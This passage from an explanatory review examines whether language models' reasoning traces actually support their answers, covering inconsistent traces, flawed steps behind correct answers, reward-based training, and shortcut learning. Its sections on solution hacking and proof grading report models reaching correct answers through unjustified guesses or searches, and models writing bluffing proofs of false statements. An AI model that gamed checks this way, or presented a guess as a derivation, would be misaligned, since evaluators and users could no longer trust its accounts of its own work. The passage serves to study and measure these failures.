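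These steady rates suggest that added randomness isn't the cause. But at temperature 0 a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so a fixed fault should return almost every time on the same chain. On the 31 original chains, the error returned only 46% of the time, which makes "structural" seem too strong a word for it. Still, that is far above the overall rate of about 6%, so something about those chains makes the error more likely.

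The other models are a bigger problem for the claim. o3-mini also generates text one token at a time, and it made one error in 2,250 chains at depths 6 to 10. Claude nearly stopped making the error at depth 8. The researchers hypothesize that seven steps may be just too long for Claude to pick out its answer reliably, and that it may switch to a more cautious strategy on longer chains, but no separate evidence shows such a switch. The 14 errors at depth 6 also make a sharp threshold at 7 less likely. The results support the narrower claim that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes had this problem on chains of about this length under this prompt.

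In all 31 errors, Claude answered False when the correct answer was True, although True was correct for about 52% of the chains. Random errors would have gone in both directions. The researchers infer that the model defaults to False when uncertainty builds up over a long chain. The prompt may also have contributed. It asked for a single word, but Claude wrote several hundred tokens, and the prompt didn't specify how to mark which "True" or "False" was the answer in a longer response.

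So the fault may have been partly in the answer extraction. Traces about truth tables contain "True" and "False" many times, and a parser that picked up a stray "False" would turn correct responses into errors in this direction. Changing the temperature would make little difference to such a fault. The lookup prompt could also fix it, because the prompt ends with a line for the final answer and so changes where the answer appears as well as how the model works. The rereading test doesn't rule it out either, because the researchers asked for the value of the last step, not the answer the response had declared.

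Some evidence counts against this explanation. A parser that searched for "False" anywhere would have failed nearly every written-out chain whose answer was True, and Claude got most of those right. Longer traces contain more stray words, yet errors decreased at depth 8. For this explanation to hold, the parser would have to fail on some format that Claude used mainly at depths 6 and 7. The researchers also report that a program confirmed the declared "False" in each response, which is good evidence unless that program misread the responses in the same way. They had already found and corrected a token limit that cut off long responses. Reading the last lines of the 31 responses could settle most of this, as could rerunning the chains with only a fixed answer line added to the standard prompt.

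*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* also provides evidence on how far answers depend on traces. Researchers fine-tuned language models on questions paired with either correct or incorrect traces, but always with the correct final answer, then checked every sub-step of the traces the models produced on new problems. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. The other 72% may include many problems with incorrect traces, so it isn't the rate at which correct traces came with wrong answers. Training on wrong traces followed by right answers is also unusual, and it does little to teach a model to base its answer on its trace.

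### Valid steps on the wrong route

A model can also make only valid deductions and still fail because they don't lead to the goal. Suppose the premises are that Tom is a cat, all cats are carnivores, all cats are mammals and all mammals are animals, and the model has to prove that Tom is an animal. "Tom is a carnivore" follows from the premises, but none of them leads from there to "Tom is an animal". If the model stops there, or answers that the claim can't be proved, each deduction up to that point is still correct.

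In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2023), Saparov and He studied GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two early OpenAI models. They generated small fictional worlds from logical rules so that they could convert each reasoning trace into a formal proof and check it. The models were good at individual deductions but poor at planning. When several valid steps were available, they did not explore the options systematically.

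*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests how well models find different derivations of the same conclusion. It has 900 problems, each with between 2 and 19 valid derivations. The model receives the premises and the conclusion and has to give as many separate derivations as it can. A premise that is essential to one derivation may be a distraction in another. In the paper's illustration, the conclusion is that Emma can enter a vault, and the premises allow her to use a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort.

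To grade the derivations, a language model translates each step into formal logic, and a theorem prover called Prover9 checks whether the step follows from the premises cited for it. Prover9 also checks whether those premises are enough to prove the conclusion. The combined system agreed with human experts on about 99% of steps and 95% of whole proofs.

| Model | Found at least one valid derivation | Share of all derivations found |
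|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88.0% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0% | 16.5% |
| o3 | 58.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 6.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models commit early to one route and neglect the alternatives. The right-hand column shows that even the best model missed many derivations. But one valid derivation is enough to answer an ordinary question. If a model has shown that Emma can get in with her PIN, it doesn't also need to find the fingerprint route. Gemini found a valid derivation for almost every problem.

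The errors give only limited support to the idea that models take valid steps along a wrong route. Most were invalid deductions or steps that cited too few premises. The models often invented an intermediate claim to connect what they had so far to the required conclusion. This may be partly due to the format, since the prompt supplies the conclusion and a model at a dead end can make up the missing link to it. In an open question, the same dead end might instead lead to a wrong answer after valid steps.

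If models failed mainly because they chose bad routes, problems with many good routes should be much easier. o3's success rate rose from 54.3% on problems with two to four derivations to 65.7% on those with eight or more. Gemini's rose from 93.0% to 97.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell slightly, from 13.7% to 11.7%. Longer derivations can't be hiding a larger benefit, because the number of derivations was almost unrelated to their length. Route selection probably matters, but on these problems it seems to cause fewer failures than faulty deductions. Gao and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their university problems.

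### Sound ideas and wrong grids

Some studies credit a model with good reasoning if it grasps the right idea, even if it then misapplies it. ConceptARC puzzles suit this approach because the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be a way of moving or recolouring shapes.

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, had a model attempt 160 of these puzzles three times each. A separate judge model read only the trace and scored how well the solver understood the concept. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, the score and the answer did not match, either because a correct answer came from flawed reasoning or because the solver understood the concept but answered incorrectly.

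The paper's abstract does not give the number of each kind, so anywhere from almost none to almost all of the 182 could combine sound understanding with a wrong answer. Even in those cases, the trace may not be valid. If a solver correctly infers that it should fill every closed shape with red and then misses one cell, it has understood the concept but made an error in applying it. The judging was not designed to catch that error. The three attempts also disagreed 34% of the time, so some of the mismatches may be slips that another attempt would not repeat.

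An earlier ConceptARC study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), found a much closer match between stated rules and answers. Models had to state the rule in words as part of their answer, and people graded the rules by hand. The stated rule fitted the model's own grid in almost all cases, whether the grid was right or wrong. This suggests that most wrong grids came from a wrong rule, at least as the models stated it. The two results may still be compatible, since this one is based on a short rule given with the answer, while the other is based on a judge's reading of the whole trace. Together they show that the number of mismatches can depend heavily on what the grader looks at.

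### Traces that support a different answer

Neither study shows how often a model on an ordinary benchmark gives an answer that its trace doesn't support. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured this with about 66,600 responses from six models in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Korean and Ukrainian. The multiple-choice questions came from Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test, and covered subjects such as history and politics.

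The researchers translated the non-English responses into English and removed the final answers. A judge model, Llama 4 Scout, then chose the option that the remaining reasoning supported, or marked the reasoning inconclusive. If its choice differed from the original model's answer, the trace counted as inconsistent.

The judge found that most wrong answers followed from their traces, with the share ranging from 72% to 97% depending on the model and language. We should expect this on questions of fact, where a model can reason consistently from an incorrectly recalled date to the wrong option.

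The percentage of all responses that have both a wrong answer and an inconsistent trace is an upper limit on how often a model reasoned its way to the right option and then declared another. It equals the percentage of responses with wrong answers multiplied by the share of those with an inconsistent trace.

| Model and language | Wrong answers | Inconsistent traces among them | Share of all responses |
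|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B thinking, English | 11.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-32B thinking, Korean | 18.9% | 18.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, English | 12.9% | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Hindi | 30.0% | 22.2% | 6.7% |

These ceilings are the lowest and highest among the 36 combinations of model and language, and two in between. The true rates are probably lower, because an inconsistent trace may support a different wrong option or none. Ovalle and colleagues' count includes inconclusive traces, so they overstate the result when they write that one in eight of Qwen2.5-32B's Korean responses contains reasoning that contradicts its answer.

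The ceilings also depend on the judge having read the traces correctly, and there is little evidence that it did. It chose the same option as the human annotators in 15 of the 24 cases where the annotators agreed with each other. Those cases were probably harder than most, because a judge that disagreed with people that often across all traces could hardly have found only 1% to 3% of English traces inconsistent. Still, even a modest error rate would greatly affect an estimate of only a few per cent.

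Part of the difference between languages may come from translation. The judge saw machine translations of all the Korean and Hindi traces, but saw the English traces in the original. A mistranslated name or a lost negation could make a consistent trace look inconsistent. The researchers checked a small sample of translations by hand, but it would be a stronger test if judges who read Korean or Hindi graded the original traces.

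## When the answer is right and the steps are not

A right answer can also follow steps that don't justify it. For example, how many odd numbers, counting up from 1, add up to 2,500? The answer is 50, because the first n odd numbers average n, so they add up to n × n, and 50 × 50 = 2,500.

A model could arrive at 50 without that argument. It could recall the answer from a copy of the question in its training data, or guess 50 because it is a round number. It could make two errors that cancel, such as taking the average to be 2n, getting 2n² = 2,500, and then dropping the 2. It could try candidates and find that 40 gives 1,600, 60 gives 3,600, and 50 gives 2,500. Or it could see that the first three totals are 1, 4 and 9 and conclude that the totals are always square numbers.

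The conclusion about square numbers is true, but three cases don't prove it, because a pattern can hold for several cases and then fail. When points on a circle are joined with straight lines, the maximum number of regions doubles with each point up to five (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), but six points give 31. Trying candidates is easier to defend. The total grows with each odd number added, so only one count can give 2,500, and a response that includes this reason proves its answer.

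### How often correct answers lack sound steps

In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems with a definite final answer. Both models had learned from rewards based on final answers. They got 117 answers right (80.1%), but the graders found the reasoning sound in only 58 solutions (39.7%), about half of the correct ones. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of 31 answers were right and no solution had sound reasoning. One of the graders' error categories, "solution by guess", covers relying on particular examples or spotting a pattern without proving it.

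A single calculation error or logical gap was enough to fail a solution, so some of the 59 rejected solutions may contain a good argument with a fixable mistake, like many of the flawed traces in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*.

FinChain, a benchmark of financial calculations accepted at the 2026 ACL conference, uses code instead of human graders. MBZUAI's *FinChain Benchmark for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes each problem as a small program that draws random values, such as the interest rate, and then computes the answer and every intermediate step. Its 2,900 problems cover 58 topics, with five templates per topic and ten versions of each template. The scoring method credits a model's step only if both its meaning and its number match the corresponding step in the program. Several of the 26 models tested scored much higher on final answers than on reasoning.

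Part of that gap may come from the scoring. The method allows for a model that splits one step into three, but a model that solves the problem a different valid way could still lose credit. The numbers also only have to agree within 5%, so some mistakes could pass unnoticed. For example, $1,000 at 5% interest grows to $1,102.50 in two years. A model that leaves out compounding gets $1,100, which is only 0.2% too low.

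### What answer-based training rewards

Guo and colleagues blame these flaws on training that rewards only final answers. A solution with flawed steps can indeed earn that reward if its answer is right. But their study includes no models from before such training, so it can't show that the training made the reasoning worse.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it makes the reasoning better. Their main assumption is that valid traces lead to the right answer more often than flawed ones do. Let v be the share of a model's traces that are valid, a and b the success rates of valid and flawed traces, and s the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of responses, the average values under DeepSeek's formula are

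valid trace: (1 − v)(a − b) / s

flawed trace: −v(a − b) / s

If valid traces reach the right answer more often than flawed ones (a > b), valid traces have a positive average value and flawed ones a negative one, so training makes valid traces more common. Suppose 30% of traces are valid, and that these succeed 90% of the time while flawed ones succeed 20% of the time. Then 41% of answers are right, with each right answer worth +1.20 and each wrong one −0.83. Valid traces average +1.00 and flawed ones −0.43.

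But this average covers all flawed traces, and some shortcuts work much better than others. In the same group, a pattern guess that succeeded 95% of the time would earn +1.10 on average, more than a valid derivation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce a bias that happens to produce right answers. The theorem therefore gives the least protection on problems where a shortcut is reliable.

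They also offer experimental evidence based on CoT-Pass@K, their stricter version of pass@k. It gives credit only if at least one of K attempts has both the right answer and a trace that a judge model approves. Suppose a model makes four attempts, two of them have the right answer, and the judge approves the trace of one of those two. Two attempts picked at random have a 5/6 chance of including a right answer, but only a 1/2 chance of including a right answer with an approved trace.

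Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after answer-based training. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up on Pass@K when both models had many attempts, but it stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K even with 1,024 attempts. The benefit of the training was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. In their own training run, the share of correct answers whose traces were approved began to rise almost at once. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

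These results depend on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested it by altering 720 correct solutions. The judge accepted 90% of the originals, 92% of the copies with one number changed in the middle, and 71% of the copies with a wrong final answer. Two larger judges rejected most of the wrong answers but also missed the changed number.

A judge that overlooks one altered number may still notice bigger faults, such as a missing argument. One of the larger judges approved 61.6% of the correct solutions from older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from newer models, so it was responding to some difference between them. Wen and colleagues also read many traces by hand and found that the untrained model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Their comparison probably reflects a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.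 Requiring approved traces also makes little difference for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues found that it lowered their scores over 64 attempts by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 19.7 for the older models.

Other training studies are less favourable. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers and found that the share of flawed traces among correct responses stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. Valid reasoning could still have increased overall. For example, if accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with that share constant, valid solutions would rise from 14% of attempts to 42%, and flawed solutions with right answers from 6% to 18%.

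Ding and colleagues then changed the reward to +1 for a sound solution, 0 for a right answer with flawed steps, and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training most attempts fail, so a reward of 0 is above average and the model still learns from its flawed successes. Once most attempts succeed, 0 falls below average and training discourages flawed successes. The change reduced their share and improved accuracy on the AIME. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that removing correct responses with weak steps from the training data improved both accuracy and step quality. The accuracy gains from both methods suggest that training on flawed successes can make a model less accurate.

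A model can also improve without relying on its trace. Yu and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, its answers came to depend less on the trace, and on 17 it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the trace alone. On the puzzles whose final traces scored lowest on both measures, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

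But a model won't necessarily exploit a loophole in its reward more and more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that when coding models were trained with tests that let some wrong programs pass, the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat while the models improved.

### Solution hacking

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of undeserved right answers in recent models. It defines a solution hack as a solution that reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut instead of the ability the problem is supposed to test.

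A solution qualifies if it meets three criteria. The shortcut must replace a step central to the problem, so guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count. It must also bypass the ability in question, which rules out unusual but legitimate methods. And the solution must fail to establish its answer independently of the shortcut, for example by showing only that a candidate answer meets some of the problem's conditions.

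In Ren and colleagues' main example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and infers that the primes must be close to it. It then tests the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality and multiplies runs of six primes until one gives the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the expected number theory. Other models guessed more openly. One wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposed a candidate and checked it.

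To measure how common this is, the researchers had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts, who didn't know which solutions an early automatic detector had flagged, judged 35.2% to be hacks. This isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately included many flagged solutions.

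They used the labels to build a better detector, a panel of the same three models that decides by majority vote. No model judges its own solutions, so when one of the three wrote the solution, the other two must agree before the panel flags a hack. The panel is given the problem and the solution but not the answer key. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 75.4% of the labelled solutions.

The researchers then applied the panel to 3,528 solutions from eleven models. It flagged 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert-written questions. In a separate set of 603 solutions to easy textbook problems, it flagged 2.2%. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, which the formal definition of a hack excludes, so they measure how often models take shortcuts rather than how many of their points are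 undeserved.

The increase with difficulty also depends partly on which models are included, because the harder sets include weaker models such as GPT-4.1 while the easy set includes only leading ones. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates still rise steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%. Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate. On PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark, it was only 16%, perhaps because the answers are formulas, which are harder to find by trial and error than whole numbers.

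For undeserved points, the relevant figure is the share of correct answers that came from hacks, which ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. Removing those answers gives derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly and without solution hacking:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − hacked share of correct answers)

| Model | Accuracy | Hacked share of correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
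|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models but only the third-highest adjusted accuracy, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison slightly favours Gemini because it is on the panel, so flagging one of its solutions required two votes out of two, rather than the two out of three required for GPT-5.5.

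Adjusted accuracy differs from the share of items with both a valid trace and a correct answer, because an error-free search can still count as a hack and a real attempt at the derivation can contain a slip. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers, it passed 14.7% of the hacks and found errors in 53.0% of the clean solutions.

The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that answer-based training encourages hacking, because it always rewards guessing and checking over giving up. The hacking rate fell from 49.5% with GPT-5.1 to 37.0% with GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% with Gemini 2.5 to 13.4% with Gemini 3.1. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. If answer-based training does encourage hacking, something else in the development of these models often outweighs its effect.

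### When search is legitimate reasoning

Mathematicians and scientists also test candidates, and a search can prove its result, as it does in the six-primes example. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so once the model has found six primes with the right product, no other six can work. The solution therefore doesn't seem to meet the researchers' third criterion for a hack. Choosing where to search by taking the sixth root also took some mathematical understanding. Calling the solution a hack depends on the claim that the problem was meant to test some other derivation, and Ren and colleagues don't say what that derivation is.

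Their general reply is that the same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another, depending on its role. For example, two chemistry solutions both tested candidates, but only the first showed that its answer was the right one. In the first, the model had to identify a metal salt. It turned the data into an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of the compound, then tried iron, checked every condition and ruled out the alternatives. In the second, the model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It thought of thallium sulfate, found that it fitted, and stopped without checking thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), neither of which fits.

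This reply works well for the thallium salt, where the argument has an identifiable gap. It works less well when a search leaves no gap and the only objection is that the problem called for another method. Benchmarks rarely specify the method, so the grader has to infer it. Ren and colleagues accept that the idea applies only to problems meant to test a derivation. An early version of the detector flagged 75.5% of solutions to knowledge questions, where recall is the intended method.

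### Whether the hack rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly reported. Among the solutions labelled by experts, it missed 40 of 103 hacks (39%) and flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%), so it reported 95 hacks instead of 103.

That balance depends on how common hacks are. If h is the true share of hacks and the error rates stay the same, then

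flagged share = 0.61 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h)

The share of solutions the panel flags equals the true rate of hacks, h, when h is about 30%. The panel undercounts hacks at higher rates (it would flag 39% of solutions if h were 50%) and overcounts them at lower rates (21% if h were 10%).

The panel's error rates must vary between sets of solutions. If they were constant, the panel would flag at least 17% of any set, but it flagged only 2.2% on the easy problems and 12.3% of Kimi K3's solutions on the harder ones. False alarms must be rarer in those cases, so the formula can't give a reliable correction. If the rates held for both harder sets, the true figure would be about 26% for competition problems, slightly below the reported 28.3%, and about 46% for HLE, well above the reported 37.4%.

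There is better evidence that the detectors miss hacks. For the early detector, the researchers calculated what share of the flagged solutions experts confirmed as hacks, and what share of the passed solutions experts found to be hacks. They weighted these two shares by how often the detector flagged solutions in the full collection, because the labelled sample contained extra flagged solutions. For the three strongest models at the time, this raised the estimated hack rate from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The chemistry estimate is weak because the detector and the experts agreed there only slightly more often than they would by chance. Only one expert labelled each solution, so it is hard to know how much of the disagreement came from the detector's errors.

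So the rates for those models on hard problems are probably too low overall. This is less certain for individual models, since Gemini's 8.2% is small enough that a modest number of false alarms could account for much of it. It is also less certain for the hacked share of correct answers, because the published error rates combine solutions with right and wrong answers.

### What happens when the prompt forbids shortcuts

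If a model could have derived the answers it obtained by hacking, it should derive them when shortcuts are forbidden. Ren and colleagues tested this on the three models from the panel, using four versions of an instruction against shortcuts. The models made 1,008 attempts with each prompt. Every version allowed the model to say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The strictest required it to name its method in advance and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. The "guardrail" version required a derivation but allowed exhaustive search where that was the intended method.

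| Prompt | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The strictest instruction cut the hack rate from 22.3% to 6.9% but did not raise adjusted accuracy. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score had come from shortcuts rather than reasoning. However, 3.4 of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost came from answers that the panel had accepted as properly derived. The instruction also made the models give up on problems they could solve, especially in physics, where adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. The guardrail version removed some hacks without lowering adjusted accuracy.

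On some competition problems, the models replaced shortcuts with derivations. In mathematics, adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the prompt required proof that the answer was the only possible one. So when a model takes a shortcut on a problem it could have solved properly, the reason may be that the shortcut is easier.

One weakness of the experiment is that the instructions and the panel are based on the same expert labels. A model given these instructions may make a guess look more like a derivation, and the researchers found that their early detector sometimes accepted solutions that only looked rigorous. In one case, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The detector accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

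### Grading whole proofs

A lucky final answer earns no credit when a problem asks for a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded each solution out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. At the time, leading models matched top human competitors in contests that check only final answers.

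Almost every response included a claim to have solved the problem. The models often assumed that a pattern in small cases held in general, or called a crucial step trivial and left it out. Some also showed habits that Petrov and colleagues attribute to answer-based training. For example, on a problem that required finding all numbers with a certain property, QwQ worked out that every even number qualified, but then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer, although the problem didn't require a boxed answer.

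Those scores are now out of date. In July 2025, Dawn (2025) reported that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for a gold medal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 98.2% on that year's USAMO. The best models can therefore write full proofs at this level. The gap between final-answer and proof scores was still wider for some other models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 78.3% on final-answer competitions and 47.0% on the USAMO.

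Research problems were harder. In June 2026, the best model solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of previously unseen mathematical challenges (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The graders accepted proofs with small, easily repaired flaws (Scientific American, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

MathArena also tests whether models will offer proofs of false statements. Its BrokenArXiv benchmark alters results from recent research papers to make them false, then prompts models to prove them. Any such proof must contain an invalid step. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or states that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%. Because the prompt implies that the statement is true, the benchmark measures resistance to misleading prompts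 as well as reasoning. Still, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the USAMO, so a model that writes excellent proofs of true statements can also produce invalid proofs of false ones.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) used a program to check proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, uses a logical language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The problems are abstract, so mathematical knowledge helps little. The checker ignores minor slips in notation and finds the first real error. The researchers tested 24 models and compared some of the results with scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with final answers.

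| Model | MATH-500 | Basic proof writing in ProofGrid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The three models differ by at most four points on final answers but by as much as 59 on proofs. Because the two sets of problems are different, the table doesn't show that GPT-4.1 reached its MATH-500 answers by unsound steps. It may instead be worse at abstract logic or at using an unfamiliar language.

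Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models, including the leading ones, often wrote an invalid inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when they had to judge it on its own. Some invalid steps therefore can't be due to ignorance of the rule, since the model can apply it correctly in another setting.

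## How a model can pass a test with a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule a model learns that produces right answers but isn't the rule the test was meant to measure. Unlike a lucky guess, which explains one right answer at a time, or solution hacking, which concerns how a model solves one problem, a shortcut can work across a whole test and produce thousands of right answers.

### Rules that agree on every familiar item

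Suppose a model learns to solve short word problems. The intended rule is to work out what the story describes, but the model can also solve many of the problems with a keyword rule, adding the numbers if the problem contains "more" and subtracting if it contains "left".

| Problem | Intended rule | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 5 apples and gets 3 more. How many does she have? | 8 | 8 |
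| Ben has 9 grapes and eats 4. How many are left? | 5 | 5 |
| Cara has 7 pens, 3 more than Dan. How many does Dan have? | 4 | 10 |

If all the training and test problems resemble Ana's and Ben's, both rules score 100%, and 10,000 more problems of the same kinds would not distinguish them. If 2% of the test problems resemble Cara's, the keyword rule still scores 98%.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many rules can fit the same training examples. Some of these rules fail on new examples from the same source because they rely on accidental patterns in the training set. The intended rule works on those new examples, and so do any shortcuts. To tell the intended rule from a shortcut, an evaluator needs an out-of-distribution test, whose items differ systematically from the training items.

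"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell them apart and did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance. Nothing in the training images indicated which of the two mattered. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. A test that varied the shapes' sizes would expose a network that counted pixels, but not one that relied on position. Passing one out-of-distribution test therefore rules out only the shortcuts that the test disrupts.

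Shortcuts also arise in real data. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### The paradox of learning to reason

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found shortcuts in logic problems that are less obvious than position in a picture. They studied BERT, a 2018 model that is far smaller than today's leading models and answers without writing any steps.

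Each problem lists some facts and rules about Alice, and the task is to decide whether another statement follows from them. For example, Alice is smart and kind. If she is smart, she is evil, and if she is evil and kind, she is sad. Is she sad? Forward chaining can solve this by applying every rule whose conditions are already established, adding the results to the facts, and repeating. The first round establishes that Alice is evil, and the second establishes that she is sad, so the answer is True. The test problems use between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and they take at most six rounds to solve.

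The researchers first proved that BERT could represent this procedure. They set its parameters by hand so that the first layer sorted the text into facts, rules and question, and each later layer carried out one round of forward chaining. A BERT with n layers can solve every problem that takes up to n − 2 rounds. The standard twelve-layer version they built solved all problems of up to ten rounds, so if a trained BERT failed at six, the network's capacity could not be the reason.

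They then trained BERT on examples generated in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The "labels first" method randomly marks each statement True or False and then picks facts and rules that fit those labels. Either method can produce any problem in the set, but some problems are more likely under one than the other. Each method supplied 560,000 problems, split between training and testing.

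| Training problems | Test problems | 0 rounds | 3 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

BERT was nearly perfect on problems generated by the method it had trained on, but sometimes did little better than chance on problems from the other method. Forward chaining works the same way however a problem is generated, so BERT had not learned it. Training on both kinds of problem raised accuracy on both, to 95.6% at six rounds. But when the researchers slightly altered the labels-first method so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at six rounds fell to 55.2%.

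A model can pass with a shortcut because simple statistics of a problem, such as its number of rules, often predict the answer. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules are more often True. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was True for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model that answered True to every 80-rule problem would therefore be right 92.7% of the time without applying any of the rules.

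The researchers tested whether BERT used this cue by building a balanced set in which True and False were about equally common at each number of rules up to 80. At six rounds, the ordinary BERT scored 95.5% on the original problems and 88.3% on the balanced ones. They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the balanced problems were somewhat harder, since even a BERT trained on the balanced set scored lower on it (94.4%) than on the original problems (97.0%). Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on labels-first problems at six rounds from 57.3% to 68.1%. Most of the gap remained, so the number of rules can't have been the only cue.

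Removing every cue is impractical. Among rules-first problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% were True. Among those that also had a particular number of rules and a particular average length of facts and rules, 99.1% were True. To balance True and False answers for that one combination, the researchers would have needed at least 55 times as many problems to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues show that a network can score almost perfectly with the wrong rule even when it could represent the right one. They expect their conclusion to extend to other Transformers, the family of networks that includes today's language models, but they tested only BERT. Current models train on far more varied text and can write out intermediate steps, so this result doesn't show that they rely on similar cues.

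### Skipped steps inside the model

In the BERT study, researchers inferred the model's rule mainly from its answers. Others look inside the network for the intermediate results that a step-by-step solution would need. In *Opening the Black Box*, a January 2026 survey of this work, Pan, Liang and colleagues conclude that models often skip the intermediate steps and rely on direct associations or surface patterns. Most of their evidence on skipped steps comes from models that answer without writing a trace.

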